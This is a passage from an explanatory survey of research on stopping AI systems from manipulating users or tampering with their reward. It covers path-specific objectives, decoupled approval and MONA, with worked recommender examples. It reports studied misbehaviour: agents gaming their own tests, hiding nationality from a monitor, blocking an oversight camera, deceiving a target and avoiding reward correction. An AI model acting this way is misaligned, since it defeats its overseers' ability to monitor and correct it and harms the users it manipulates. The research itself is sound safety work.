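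Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think for themselves and many sources influence them in different directions. A single case of ordinary behavior causing harm shows that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable. Stability is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it has to come from the specific setting. In Carroll and colleagues' recommender experiment, the simulated users' tastes were unstable, since even a recommender that ignored the future shifted those tastes.

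### Scoring an action as if it had not changed the user

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world at time $t$ into a delicate part $Z_t$ and a robust part $S_t$. In the news example, the user's tastes are delicate. How often the user opens the app could be robust, if the company is willing to let the recommender increase it.

To score an action $a$, the designer first picks a default action $\bar a$ and a policy $\pi$ for all later steps. The designer then works out which values the delicate state would take after the default action, written $Z_{\bar a}$. The score of $a$ is the return from taking $a$ and then following $\pi$, with these values substituted wherever the delicate state affects anything else:

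$$U_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}.$$

Suppose the news recommender's default action on day 1 is to serve, and the later policy serves varied users and shows extreme content to narrow ones. After the default action, the user stays varied for all ten days. Pushing on day 1 earns 2 clicks that day. The calculation still treats the user as varied on the other nine days, so the later policy serves and earns 45. Pushing scores 2 + 45 = 47 and serving scores 50, so the recommender serves. Pushing is also 3 clicks worse on every later day.

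Without the substitution, pushing was 33 clicks better, because it lost 3 clicks on day 1 and gained 36 from the user's new tastes. The path-specific objective counts only the loss. It is based on the path-specific effect, a concept the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 2001. A path-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen arrows in a causal diagram. Along all other arrows, variables respond as they would have to the default action.

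Farquhar and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that the objective creates no incentive to control the delicate state. The proof takes the diagram of the whole decision problem and deletes the arrows that run into the delicate state from the present action, later actions and robust states. No path then leads from the action to the delicate state, so by the graphical test the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive over it. The proposition also says that the path-specific effect differs from the score above only by a constant:

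$$\text{effect of } a \text{ along permitted paths} = U_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a} - U_{\pi,\, \bar a}.$$

By Pearl's definition, this effect is the difference in return between $a$ and $\bar a$ in a modified model, where each deleted arrow carries the value it would have carried under $\bar a$. Since the action can no longer affect the delicate state, that state always equals $Z_{\bar a}$. The last term, the return from the default action, doesn't depend on $a$, so maximizing the effect and maximizing the score lead to the same choice. In the news example, the effect is −3 for pushing and 0 for serving.

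The proof describes incentives in the modified model, but the causal effects that the deleted arrows represent still exist in the real world. An agent that is optimal for this objective acts as though it could not affect the delicate state, but it may still change real people systematically as a side effect.

A system with a path-specific objective also has no incentive to prevent people's preferences from changing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. It considers the former often preferable, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments. A penalty for departing from a baseline, by contrast, gives the system a reason to hold people to that baseline.

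The objective would protect Charlie, whom a system could make anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more. If his preferences are the delicate state, the calculation keeps his target at two units of water, so making him anxious earns the system no reward. The objective would not protect Derek, the reluctant poet. The system earns reward for encouraging him because this changes his life, which is a permitted path, and the calculation ignores that he comes to hate poetry.

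### Filling in the missing values

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the values to substitute. The most principled is a policy baseline, for which the designer picks a trustworthy policy and simulates how the delicate state would evolve under it. If no simulator is good enough, the designer can use a state baseline, which is a rule for how the state usually changes, such as that tastes drift slowly toward existing favorites. The simplest is a fixed state, which holds the delicate state at its present value and makes sense if that value changes little.

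Whatever the method, the substituted values must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive to manipulate reappears. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the values depend fully on the action.

| Source of the user's future tastes | Serve on day 1 | Push on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| fixed state: the user stays varied | 50 | 47 |
| policy baseline under which users turn narrow on day 2 | 86 | 83 |
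| real consequences of each action (ordinary training) | 50 | 83 |

The second row uses a bad baseline, such as random recommendations on a platform full of extreme content. A penalty with a baseline like this widened pushing's lead, but here pushing still scores 3 clicks lower because both scores use the same future tastes. A bad baseline can do damage in other ways, for example by leading the recommender to commission extreme articles for an audience it wrongly predicts.

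The designer also has to draw the causal diagram, decide which parts of it are delicate, and at least partly observe those parts. Deciding what is delicate is partly a moral judgment, and psychological states such as beliefs are difficult to observe.

### Why experiments can't settle the values

An experiment can measure the path-specific effect over a single step, but generally not over several, even with unlimited users. Farquhar and colleagues take this limit from a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. The problem arises when the action affects a variable that then affects the return along both a permitted path and a forbidden one. The robust state after the first action is such a variable, since it can affect later reward both directly and by changing the delicate state.

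A small example shows the problem. Suppose that feeds A and B each keep half of all users up late. Staying up late gives users a habit of opening the app, which is robust, and hardens their opinions, which are delicate. The next day, users click only if they have both the habit and the hardened opinions. To score feed A with feed B as the default, we combine the habits users would have with A and the opinions they would have with B, so the score is the share of users who would stay up late whichever feed they were given.

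If both feeds keep the same people up, that share is a half. If A keeps up exactly the people who would go to bed early with B, it is zero. We can't distinguish these cases by experiment, because nobody can show the same user both feeds on the same night. The share would be a quarter if a user's reactions to the two feeds were independent, but we can't confirm that from the data.

In a simulator, the designer can rerun the same user with the same random events, so the problem doesn't arise. Outside a simulator, the score depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Errors in these assumptions can make the agent misjudge its options, but they don't restore the incentive to manipulate as long as the substituted values don't depend on the agent's action.

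### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so much time that the reward is only 1. The short path is worth 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can clear the way by barging the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself. The person's position is the delicate state.

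The outcomes are scored with an "oracle" return that includes a penalty of 11 for barging. In a case this simple, designers could add that penalty to the reward, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty.

| Agent | Behavior | Actual return | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
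| path-specific, with random errors | takes the long path unless the person ends up in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Because the path-specific agent uses a fixed state, it calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. In those calculations, barging would not open the short path, so the agent goes the long way.

In the last row, the agent acts at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. It then sees that the person is in the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases, and an agent that stuck to the long path after such an accident would have a lower oracle return. The same responsiveness is less appealing in the news example, because the recommender will show extreme content to a user who turns narrow for any reason, from then on.

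The objective also gives the agent no reason to leave the person alone. Under the stated payoffs, barging and then taking the long path earns 1, the same as taking the long path immediately. A penalty for delay would favor not barging, but any small unrelated benefit from barging could outweigh it, which is why stability matters.

### Recommenders that compete for accuracy

The method's main test, also from 2022, used a simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built to study how a second layer of training can make a harmless learner harmful. The recommender predicts which type of article a user will click. Ordinary training improves each prediction separately, without accounting for how recommendations change users over time. In the simulation, users become more interested in the topics they see at the top of the page, and those who like what they see visit more often.

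The second layer is population-based training, which runs many recommenders side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. If a recommender's users have become easier to predict, it scores well and is copied, even though its own training did not reward it for changing them. In Krueger and colleagues' runs with 20 recommenders, this layer made accuracy rise faster and users' interests shift sooner and further. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%.

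They found the same effect in a simpler test, where an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore always defect, but with population-based training it often learned to cooperate. Even without population-based training, Q-learning agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move and is now receiving the extra point.

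Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that after one learner changes people, a different learner deals with them. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behavior in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues reran the news simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a recommender may win loyalty by giving good service. They changed only the score used to select which recommenders get copied, so that it measured how well each would have done with substituted interests. Depending on the version, the substitutes were the users' initial interests, the interests users would have developed under random recommendations, or interests that changed so that each user's favorite topic became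 slightly more attractive at every step.

Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary population-based training, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was similar. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping initially looked effective only because it slowed learning, and it later improved accuracy and led to more drift.

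The simulated users' interests still drifted, however. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because these users always come to like what they see. Their interests drift faster when they see the same topic repeatedly, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them their favorite topic. The designers built this instability into the simulation, so we can't infer from the result how unstable real users' tastes are.

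### When good service does the harm

The news example can show the same failure. Suppose serving now turns a varied user narrow with probability 0.1 a day, perhaps because the most popular ordinary articles have a slight political slant. The recommender also has a harmless option that gets 4 clicks from a varied user and never changes anyone's tastes.

On day 1, serving earns 5 clicks and the harmless option earns 4. The substituted tastes are the same for both options from day 2 onward, so serving scores 1 click more. The same is true on every day that a user is still varied, so the recommender always serves. By day 10, a user has had nine chances to turn narrow, and $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%, of users have done so.

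Under the path-specific objective, users spend about 3.5 days narrow on average, which is still better than the nine days every user spends narrow when the recommender pushes everyone on day 1. But it exceeds the earlier budget of 3 narrow days, and the recommender could have avoided all narrow days by giving up 1 click a day under its own scoring. A budget or a penalty can account for this harm because it measures what happens to users, which the path-specific objective leaves out by design.

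Farquhar and colleagues describe a realistic case in which the content that most interests a person with a certain worldview also radicalizes them. The recommender benefits only from the interest, but it can't produce that interest without the radicalization. They call such outcomes "incentivized side-effects" and leave them to future work. In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward and colleagues likewise say that path-specific objectives don't help against echo chambers. They suggest combining these objectives with other techniques, but note that penalizing influence would bring back some of the bad incentives.

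Commercial pressure could lead companies to choose recommenders that narrow their users. Narrow users click more, so the recommender that always serves the narrowing option collects about 64 clicks per user, while one that always chooses the harmless option collects 40. A company that tests several recommenders on real users and keeps whichever gets the most clicks will select the one that narrows them. This selection works like population-based training, and it favors recommenders that change users even if each recommender's own objective ignores those changes. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in their simulation by applying the substitution to the selection step.

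### Earlier proposals that work the same way

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier methods also amount to substituting values for a delicate state. Most of those methods address reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward.

| Proposal | Delicate state | Substituted value |
|---|---|---|
| frozen preference model | the user's preferences | the user's original preferences |
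| current-reward-function optimization | the system's reward function | the present reward function |
| counterfactual reward | a reward function that the system is still learning | what it would have learned under a safe policy |
| decoupled approval | the channel that delivers feedback | its state after a separate action drawn from the same policy |
| context swapping | the users | users whom another recommender has influenced |

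*Agent Incentives* introduces the frozen preference model, which predicts a user's clicks and is trained separately from the recommender. The recommender is rewarded for the predicted clicks, so changing the real user's opinions has no effect on the reward. The model must predict what the user would click with their original opinions. If it is trained on ordinary click records, its predictions will reflect how earlier posts influenced the user, so *Agent Incentives* suggests training it to predict clicks on each post as if the user had seen only that post.

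Under current-reward-function optimization, the agent judges future events by the reward function it has now. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid world where an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favors rocks. Visiting a user corrects the error, but the agent can also change the reward settings itself. An ordinary agent makes the rewards for both rocks and diamonds positive and collects everything.

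An agent that judges the future by its present reward function may still avoid correction. In the example, it avoids the user if it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent has no reason to avoid correction if it plans as though its present reward function would also govern its later actions. An agent that plans this way accepts the correction in the example and gathers diamonds. An agent with a path-specific objective also has no reason to avoid correction, because the later policy in its calculation responds to the substituted state.

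Their proof assumes that the reward function can't directly affect the rest of the world. That may be reasonable for a program on a computer, but not for a person's preferences, which affect what the person does. Farquhar and colleagues' version allows such effects.

Counterfactual reward is for agents that are still learning their reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an agent to a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 to the child and being a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would recommend banker and the father doctor, the child can determine its career by choosing which parent to ask.

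Requiring that the agent's actions leave the expected result of learning unchanged is not a sufficient safeguard. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it benefits when the opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability one half, but the agent can now succeed by losing on purpose. The ban on influence can fail in a similar way because it also only requires probabilities to match.

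Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose the stronger condition that learning be "uninfluenceable", meaning that what the agent learns depends only on facts it can't change. An agent told to maximize whatever reward someone writes on a note an hour from now has an incentive to write the note itself. It loses that incentive if its objective is counterfactual, such as maximizing what the note would have said if nobody had switched the agent on. In a grid-world version of the career problem where both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking and went straight for the banker's money. It expected a return of 4.9, but its return by the correct reward function was −0.1. The agent with a counterfactual objective went for the doctor's stethoscope, and its return was 0.9.

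Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested another of these ideas with neural networks. At each step their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks a supervisor to rate the other, $k$. Training uses only the rating. If carrying out $a$ distorts the feedback by some amount $c$, the distortion contributes

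$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right] = 0$$

to the average update of the policy. The two factors separate because $a$ and $k$ are independent given the state. The second is always zero because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so no policy can make every action more likely at once.

In the main experiment, an agent collected apples in a three-dimensional world where movable blocks recorded its feedback. The agent could raise its score by pushing the blocks.

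| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| the same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

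The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Decoupled approval didn't require anybody to recognize tampering, but most of the improvement came from asking for approval one step at a time. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%.

The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount. A chatbot that puts its rater in a generous mood would roughly fit this assumption, but one that converts the rater to the political views it expresses would not, because it raises the ratings of some answers and lowers those of others. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption excludes many realistic kinds of tampering.

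Of these methods, context swapping matches a path-specific objective least closely. The learners eventually return to people they have already influenced, so the incentive weakens but doesn't disappear. The method also fails over many steps, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to the copies of the environment drifting apart. Each of these methods is safe only if the state it protects is stable, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues say had gone unacknowledged.

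### Deception and honest communication

A path-specific objective can prevent deception by ignoring any reward that comes through another agent's decision. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests this in two small games. It uses a definition that Ward had developed with other colleagues, in which an agent deceives a target about a claim if it intentionally influences the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the agent doesn't believe it.

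In one game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The target can't see which, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for acting according to its type, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target's best response is to attack whenever the signaller retreats, so always defending earns the signaller 2.9 points on average, while being honest earns 2.8. Ordinary training led the signaller to deceive the target by always defending. When the path through the target's decision was removed, the signaller could gain only the point for acting according to its type, and it learned to be honest.

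In the other game, the sender sees a number and the target has to guess it. The sender usually gains when the guess is right, but in one round out of ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. All of the sender's reward comes through the target's decision, so once the path-specific objective ignored that path, every policy scored the same and the sender learned nothing. Honest reports and lies influence the target along the same path, so removing that path from the objective removes the incentive for both.

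Sahbane and colleagues also tested a filter that checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps the best one that passes. It found the best honest policy in both games. But it must start from a safe policy, and it has to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small problems.

The second game is closer to what chatbots do, since an answer usually helps by changing what the user believes. If the designer treats all beliefs as delicate, a path-specific objective gives a chatbot no credit for informing people. If the designer treats only preferences as delicate, the chatbot gets credit for informing people but also for misleading them. A mathematics tutor is an easier case because the designer can treat the student's knowledge as robust and the student's tastes as delicate. The tutor then has a reason to teach but none to make the student like mathematics. The student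 may still come to like it, which the ban would not allow.

The method does not seem to have found new applications since 2025, though researchers have continued to use causal influence diagrams. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a diagram of its task, consult it before acting and revise it as it works. *MONA* (2025) uses the graphical test to analyze agents that learn from immediate reward and a supervisor's approval. It proves that such an agent has a control incentive over the immediate result of its action but not over any later state. The agent's designers therefore don't have to decide which parts of those later states are delicate.

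## Short horizons and a supervisor's approval

If a system counts only the reward from its current step, it can't gain by changing a person now and collecting the reward later, whatever it changes about them.

In the news example, a recommender that counts only today's clicks gets 2 for pushing and 5 for serving, so it serves every day. With a two-day horizon, pushing gets 2 + 9 = 11 clicks and serving gets 10, so it pushes. The graphical test gives the same answer for the one-day recommender, because its reward doesn't include tomorrow's clicks and so no path runs from its action through tomorrow's tastes to its reward.

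The longest safe horizon depends on how much the system gains from manipulation. If narrow users clicked 6 times a day instead of 9, pushing would produce more clicks only over five days or more (at five days, 26 clicks with pushing and 25 without). A designer who doesn't know the gain can't calculate that limit, so a single step looks like the cautious choice.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

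In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues note that earlier researchers disagreed about how the horizon affects manipulation. Some recommended short horizons to prevent it, some gave examples of manipulation within a single step, and one suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain incentives. Each view is right about some kinds of influence, because lengthening the horizon has three effects. First, the system can learn kinds of influence that take many steps, such as teaching a difficult idea or slowly wearing down a conviction. Second, influence that lowers reward at first, such as pushing, has more time to make up the loss. Third, the system counts later losses of reward that the influence causes, which can outweigh the gains.

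Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons create an incentive for influence in a simple class of dynamic-reward processes. The person has two possible cognitive states, and every action has a certain result. A particular action moves the person from the original state to the changed one, and nothing moves them back. Suppose that, over an endless future, the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it by more than some positive $\epsilon$:

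$$\bar r_{\text{changed}} - \bar r_{\text{unchanged}} > \epsilon.$$

Under these conditions, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward changes the person once the horizon is long enough. Reaching the changed state takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost along the way is limited, while the gain grows with every later step. The news example meets the conditions if narrow users never recover. Narrow users average 9 clicks a day and other users average 5, so one narrow day is enough to make up for the 3 clicks lost by pushing.

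The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and its conclusion can fail if the benefit of influence fades. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, inaction earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 on the third and 1 less on each step after that. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

### When the shortest horizon does the harm

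Clickbait is a case where a one-step horizon is the harmful one. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait gets more clicks than ordinary news today but leaves users disillusioned with the feed. Suppose clickbait gets 7 clicks from a user who trusts the feed. The next day, the disillusioned user clicks on only 2 ordinary articles and no clickbait, and that day of ordinary news restores their trust.

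A recommender with a one-day horizon shows clickbait every time trust returns. Its clicks alternate between 7 and 2 and total 45 over ten days, whereas serving every day would total 50. A recommender that looks two days ahead and makes a new plan every morning never shows clickbait. It expects more clicks from serving today and showing clickbait tomorrow (5 + 7 = 12) than from showing clickbait today (7 + 2 = 9), and the same reasoning applies the next morning. A recommender that plans all ten days at once shows clickbait only on the last day, because the user becomes disillusioned only after the episode has ended.

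According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons in work from 2019 partly to avoid clickbait, and its tests were successful. But a longer horizon can reward slower kinds of influence. If the news recommender can also push, pushing is the best plan over a three-day horizon, with 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 clicks against 17 for two days of serving and one of clickbait. Only a two-day horizon avoids both harms, because pushing then gets 11 clicks and serving first gets 12. If narrow users clicked 11 times a day, pushing would also be the best plan over two days, and no horizon would avoid both harms.

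A short horizon also doesn't help people who are already in a bad state. A one-step system leaves the original Bob alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories.

### Systems that only look short-sighted

It can be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's 2016 recommender, which was designed to maximize watch time over a user's whole session. It chose one recommendation at a time, but the quantity it maximized depended on what happened later in the session.

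Regular retraining can turn such a system into a long-run planner. Suppose the news company uses past records to predict each user's clicks over ten days, and shows whatever it predicts will get the most. Its first version serves nearly everyone but happens to push a few users on day 1. The records show 83 clicks for each of those users and 50 for each of the rest, so after retraining, the recommender pushes everyone.

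Carroll and colleagues show that this happens more generally. Each round of retraining estimates how well the current policy would do after each possible choice, then switches to the choice with the best estimate. This is a standard way to find an optimal long-run policy, and with accurate enough predictions it reaches the same result as reinforcement learning with a long horizon. Real platforms predict imperfectly and also filter and rearrange their recommendations, so it is unclear how far this happens in practice. Selection among many recommenders can have a similar effect, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' simulation.

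### Borrowing a supervisor's foresight

A truly short-sighted system misses good plans as well as bad ones. Suppose a background article gets only 3 clicks today but helps a reader enjoy a series that will get 8 clicks a day starting tomorrow. A recommender with a one-day horizon never shows the article.

At the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, a team from Google DeepMind proposed a way to supply the missing foresight. Their paper, *MONA*, takes its name from "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent still optimizes one step at a time, but its reward for that step includes a supervisor's forecast:

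$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \right].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The supervisor can be a person, a research team or another model, but must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. Training never credits an action with rewards from later steps.

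In the news example, an editor could give the background article 4 points for the interest it is likely to create, raising its score to 7, compared with 5 for serving. An editor who sees no benefit in pushing gives it 0 points, so its score stays at 2. The editor doesn't have to recognize pushing as manipulation, because pushing loses unless somebody gives it credit for its later effects. Under ordinary training, the editor would have to notice the push and penalize it by more than 33 clicks. An editor could still cause the recommender to push by wrongly expecting extreme content to benefit readers and giving it more than 3 points.

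It also matters what the supervisor forecasts. *MONA* includes a proof that if the approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would collect, the agent's policy is optimal over the full horizon, so optimizing one step at a time need not reduce performance. But when the reward is flawed, such approval brings the flaw back. An editor who forecast clicks perfectly would give 81 points to pushing on day 1 and 74 to serving, since the highest-reward plan after serving is to push on day 2. The totals are 83 and 79, the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The approval therefore has to reflect how good the future looks to the supervisor, which may differ from how much reward it will bring.

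Theorem 3.1 formally guarantees that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states. The agent has incentives to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and its supervisor's approval, whereas an ordinary agent's incentives extend to every later state and reward.

Since the approval is on that list, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the supervisor within a step, for example by making a harmful action look useful. But it has no reason to spend several steps winning the supervisor's trust to get higher ratings later. Designers may let the agent explain each action before the supervisor rates it, but this gives the agent more opportunity to mislead.

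The theorem is about incentives and doesn't guarantee good behavior over many steps. An action chosen for its immediate reward may happen to set up a later manipulation, as when popular articles gradually narrow a reader's tastes and the recommender then shows extreme content. A language model may also have undesirable goals or habits from its earlier training.

### Three tests of the method

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would not want. The experiments in *MONA* focus on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. The agents could manipulate a set of tests, a later decision or a camera, but the experiments didn't involve people whose preferences could change. The results are therefore evidence about delayed incentives in general and only indirectly about persuasion.

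In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. They told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve in training, and they think this instruction also affected what it learned.

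Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the code affect how the agent wrote tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on independent tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers ran each method ten times.

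In another experiment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalized references to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

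The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, and the monitor almost never penalized it because its summaries conveyed nationality in ways that the monitor missed. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and was unaffected by the change. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still concealed the information. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Removing a monitor's penalty may therefore not be enough to prevent concealment.

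The last experiment used a 4 by 4 grid containing an agent, two boxes and a hole, with a camera pointed at the hole. The agent got 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step, for up to 50 steps. The designers wanted it to push in one box, and the camera would then end the episode. But the agent could push in both boxes if it first used one to block the camera. The supervisor's approval of each move was the move's future value for an agent that behaved as intended. The researchers varied how many steps of reward the agent counted in addition to this approval. The agent behaved as intended with a one-step horizon but learned to block the camera with longer horizons.

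The team found the same contrast when it trained neural networks on this task. When it started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the behavior. The method can therefore remove this behavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

### How good the approval has to be

To simulate a less reliable supervisor, the researchers added random noise to the approval in the camera task. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it blocked the camera less often than with very noisy approval.

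The safe range of horizons also depends on how hard the hack is. In a variant where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons were safe when the agent needed more boxes. A real designer won't know how many steps the easiest manipulation takes, so they have to guess conservatively.

The protection failed when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. During training, the agent again learned to convey nationality in its summaries. It could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it could influence the fixed copy's decisions, and doing so earned it higher approval.

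*MONA* ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest method, supervisors predict how they themselves would finish the task after the agent's action, which rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. The researchers expect it will often be better for supervisors to judge how useful the action is to an agent that will continue the task, without watching it continue. Delegating the forecast to a stronger predictor is riskier. Traders in a prediction market on the loan task might notice the concealed information and correctly forecast a high score, and the supervisor would then unknowingly reward the concealment. At the other extreme, the supervisor waits for the real results and uses them as the reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A news company that approved posts based on their measured effect on monthly clicks would be close to that extreme.

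Supervisors can't rate every action by hand, so a practical system would probably need a model that predicts their approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this in the camera task. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a move was part of the intended behavior, and another the probability that it was part of the hack. Heath used the difference between the two as the approval score.

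| Behavior in the camera task | Ordinary training | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| scores once, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The 0.0% for learned approval is weak evidence of safety, because that agent usually failed at the task altogether. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might produce an agent that does the task as intended or one that blocks the camera. The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data that the Google DeepMind team released, so they do not independently replicate the neural-network result.

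### What the method gives up

A MONA agent can't learn a good strategy whose value depends on later steps that its supervisor doesn't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and later turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* suggests that its method would be unlikely to produce such a move, because a supervisor would not have approved it. Missing the move would be a pure loss in Go, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is flawed, a strategy that nobody understands might be brilliant or harmful, and MONA keeps the agent from learning either kind.

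The method also doesn't address manipulation within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Chatbots can do something similar when users rate individual replies. Carroll and colleagues point out that a chatbot can infer what a user wants to hear and tailor a reply to it, without planning beyond that reply. This flattery, known as sycophancy, earns an immediate reward, so shortening the horizon doesn't remove the incentive.

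The designer therefore has to choose what counts as a step. *MONA* advises making steps small enough for people to evaluate accurately, and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in any one of them. If an hour-long conversation is one step, the chatbot could gain by gradually manipulating the user during that hour. If each reply is a step, it gains nothing from preparing the user for later replies, but it can still flatter the user within a single reply.

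The *MONA* team didn't recommend the method for the systems of 2025. They thought it was probably unnecessary while developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and they advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable and developers didn't trust their monitor to catch them all. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, present the method as an alternative to helping supervisors detect bad behavior. It still seems to be at the research stage. Shah and Farquhar describe other safety work that has reached Google's production systems, including tools that detect misuse from a model's internal activity, but they don't report any such use of MONA.

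## Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

Each restriction so far requires someone to decide what counts as influence, which states are delicate or how long a step should be. A limit on distance from a trusted policy requires none of these decisions, because it restricts how far any behavior can change, harmful or not. Language model developers know this kind of limit well from RLHF, where the trusted policy is called the "reference model". According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to follow requests and has a style worth keeping.

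Training then maximizes the reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $y$ is the reply, and $\beta$ is the penalty per nat of divergence. A designer can instead cap the divergence at some $\kappa$, usually by adjusting $\beta$ during training. Any finite cap rules out replies that the reference would never give, because giving them any probability makes the divergence infinite.

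### What the limit implies for a single event

Pinsker's inequality converts a limit on divergence into a limit on the probability of any event $E$, such as a reply being manipulative:

$$|\pi(E) - \pi_0(E)| \le \sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

A cap of 0.02 nats therefore keeps every probability within 10 percentage points of its value under the reference policy. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and restricts nothing, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

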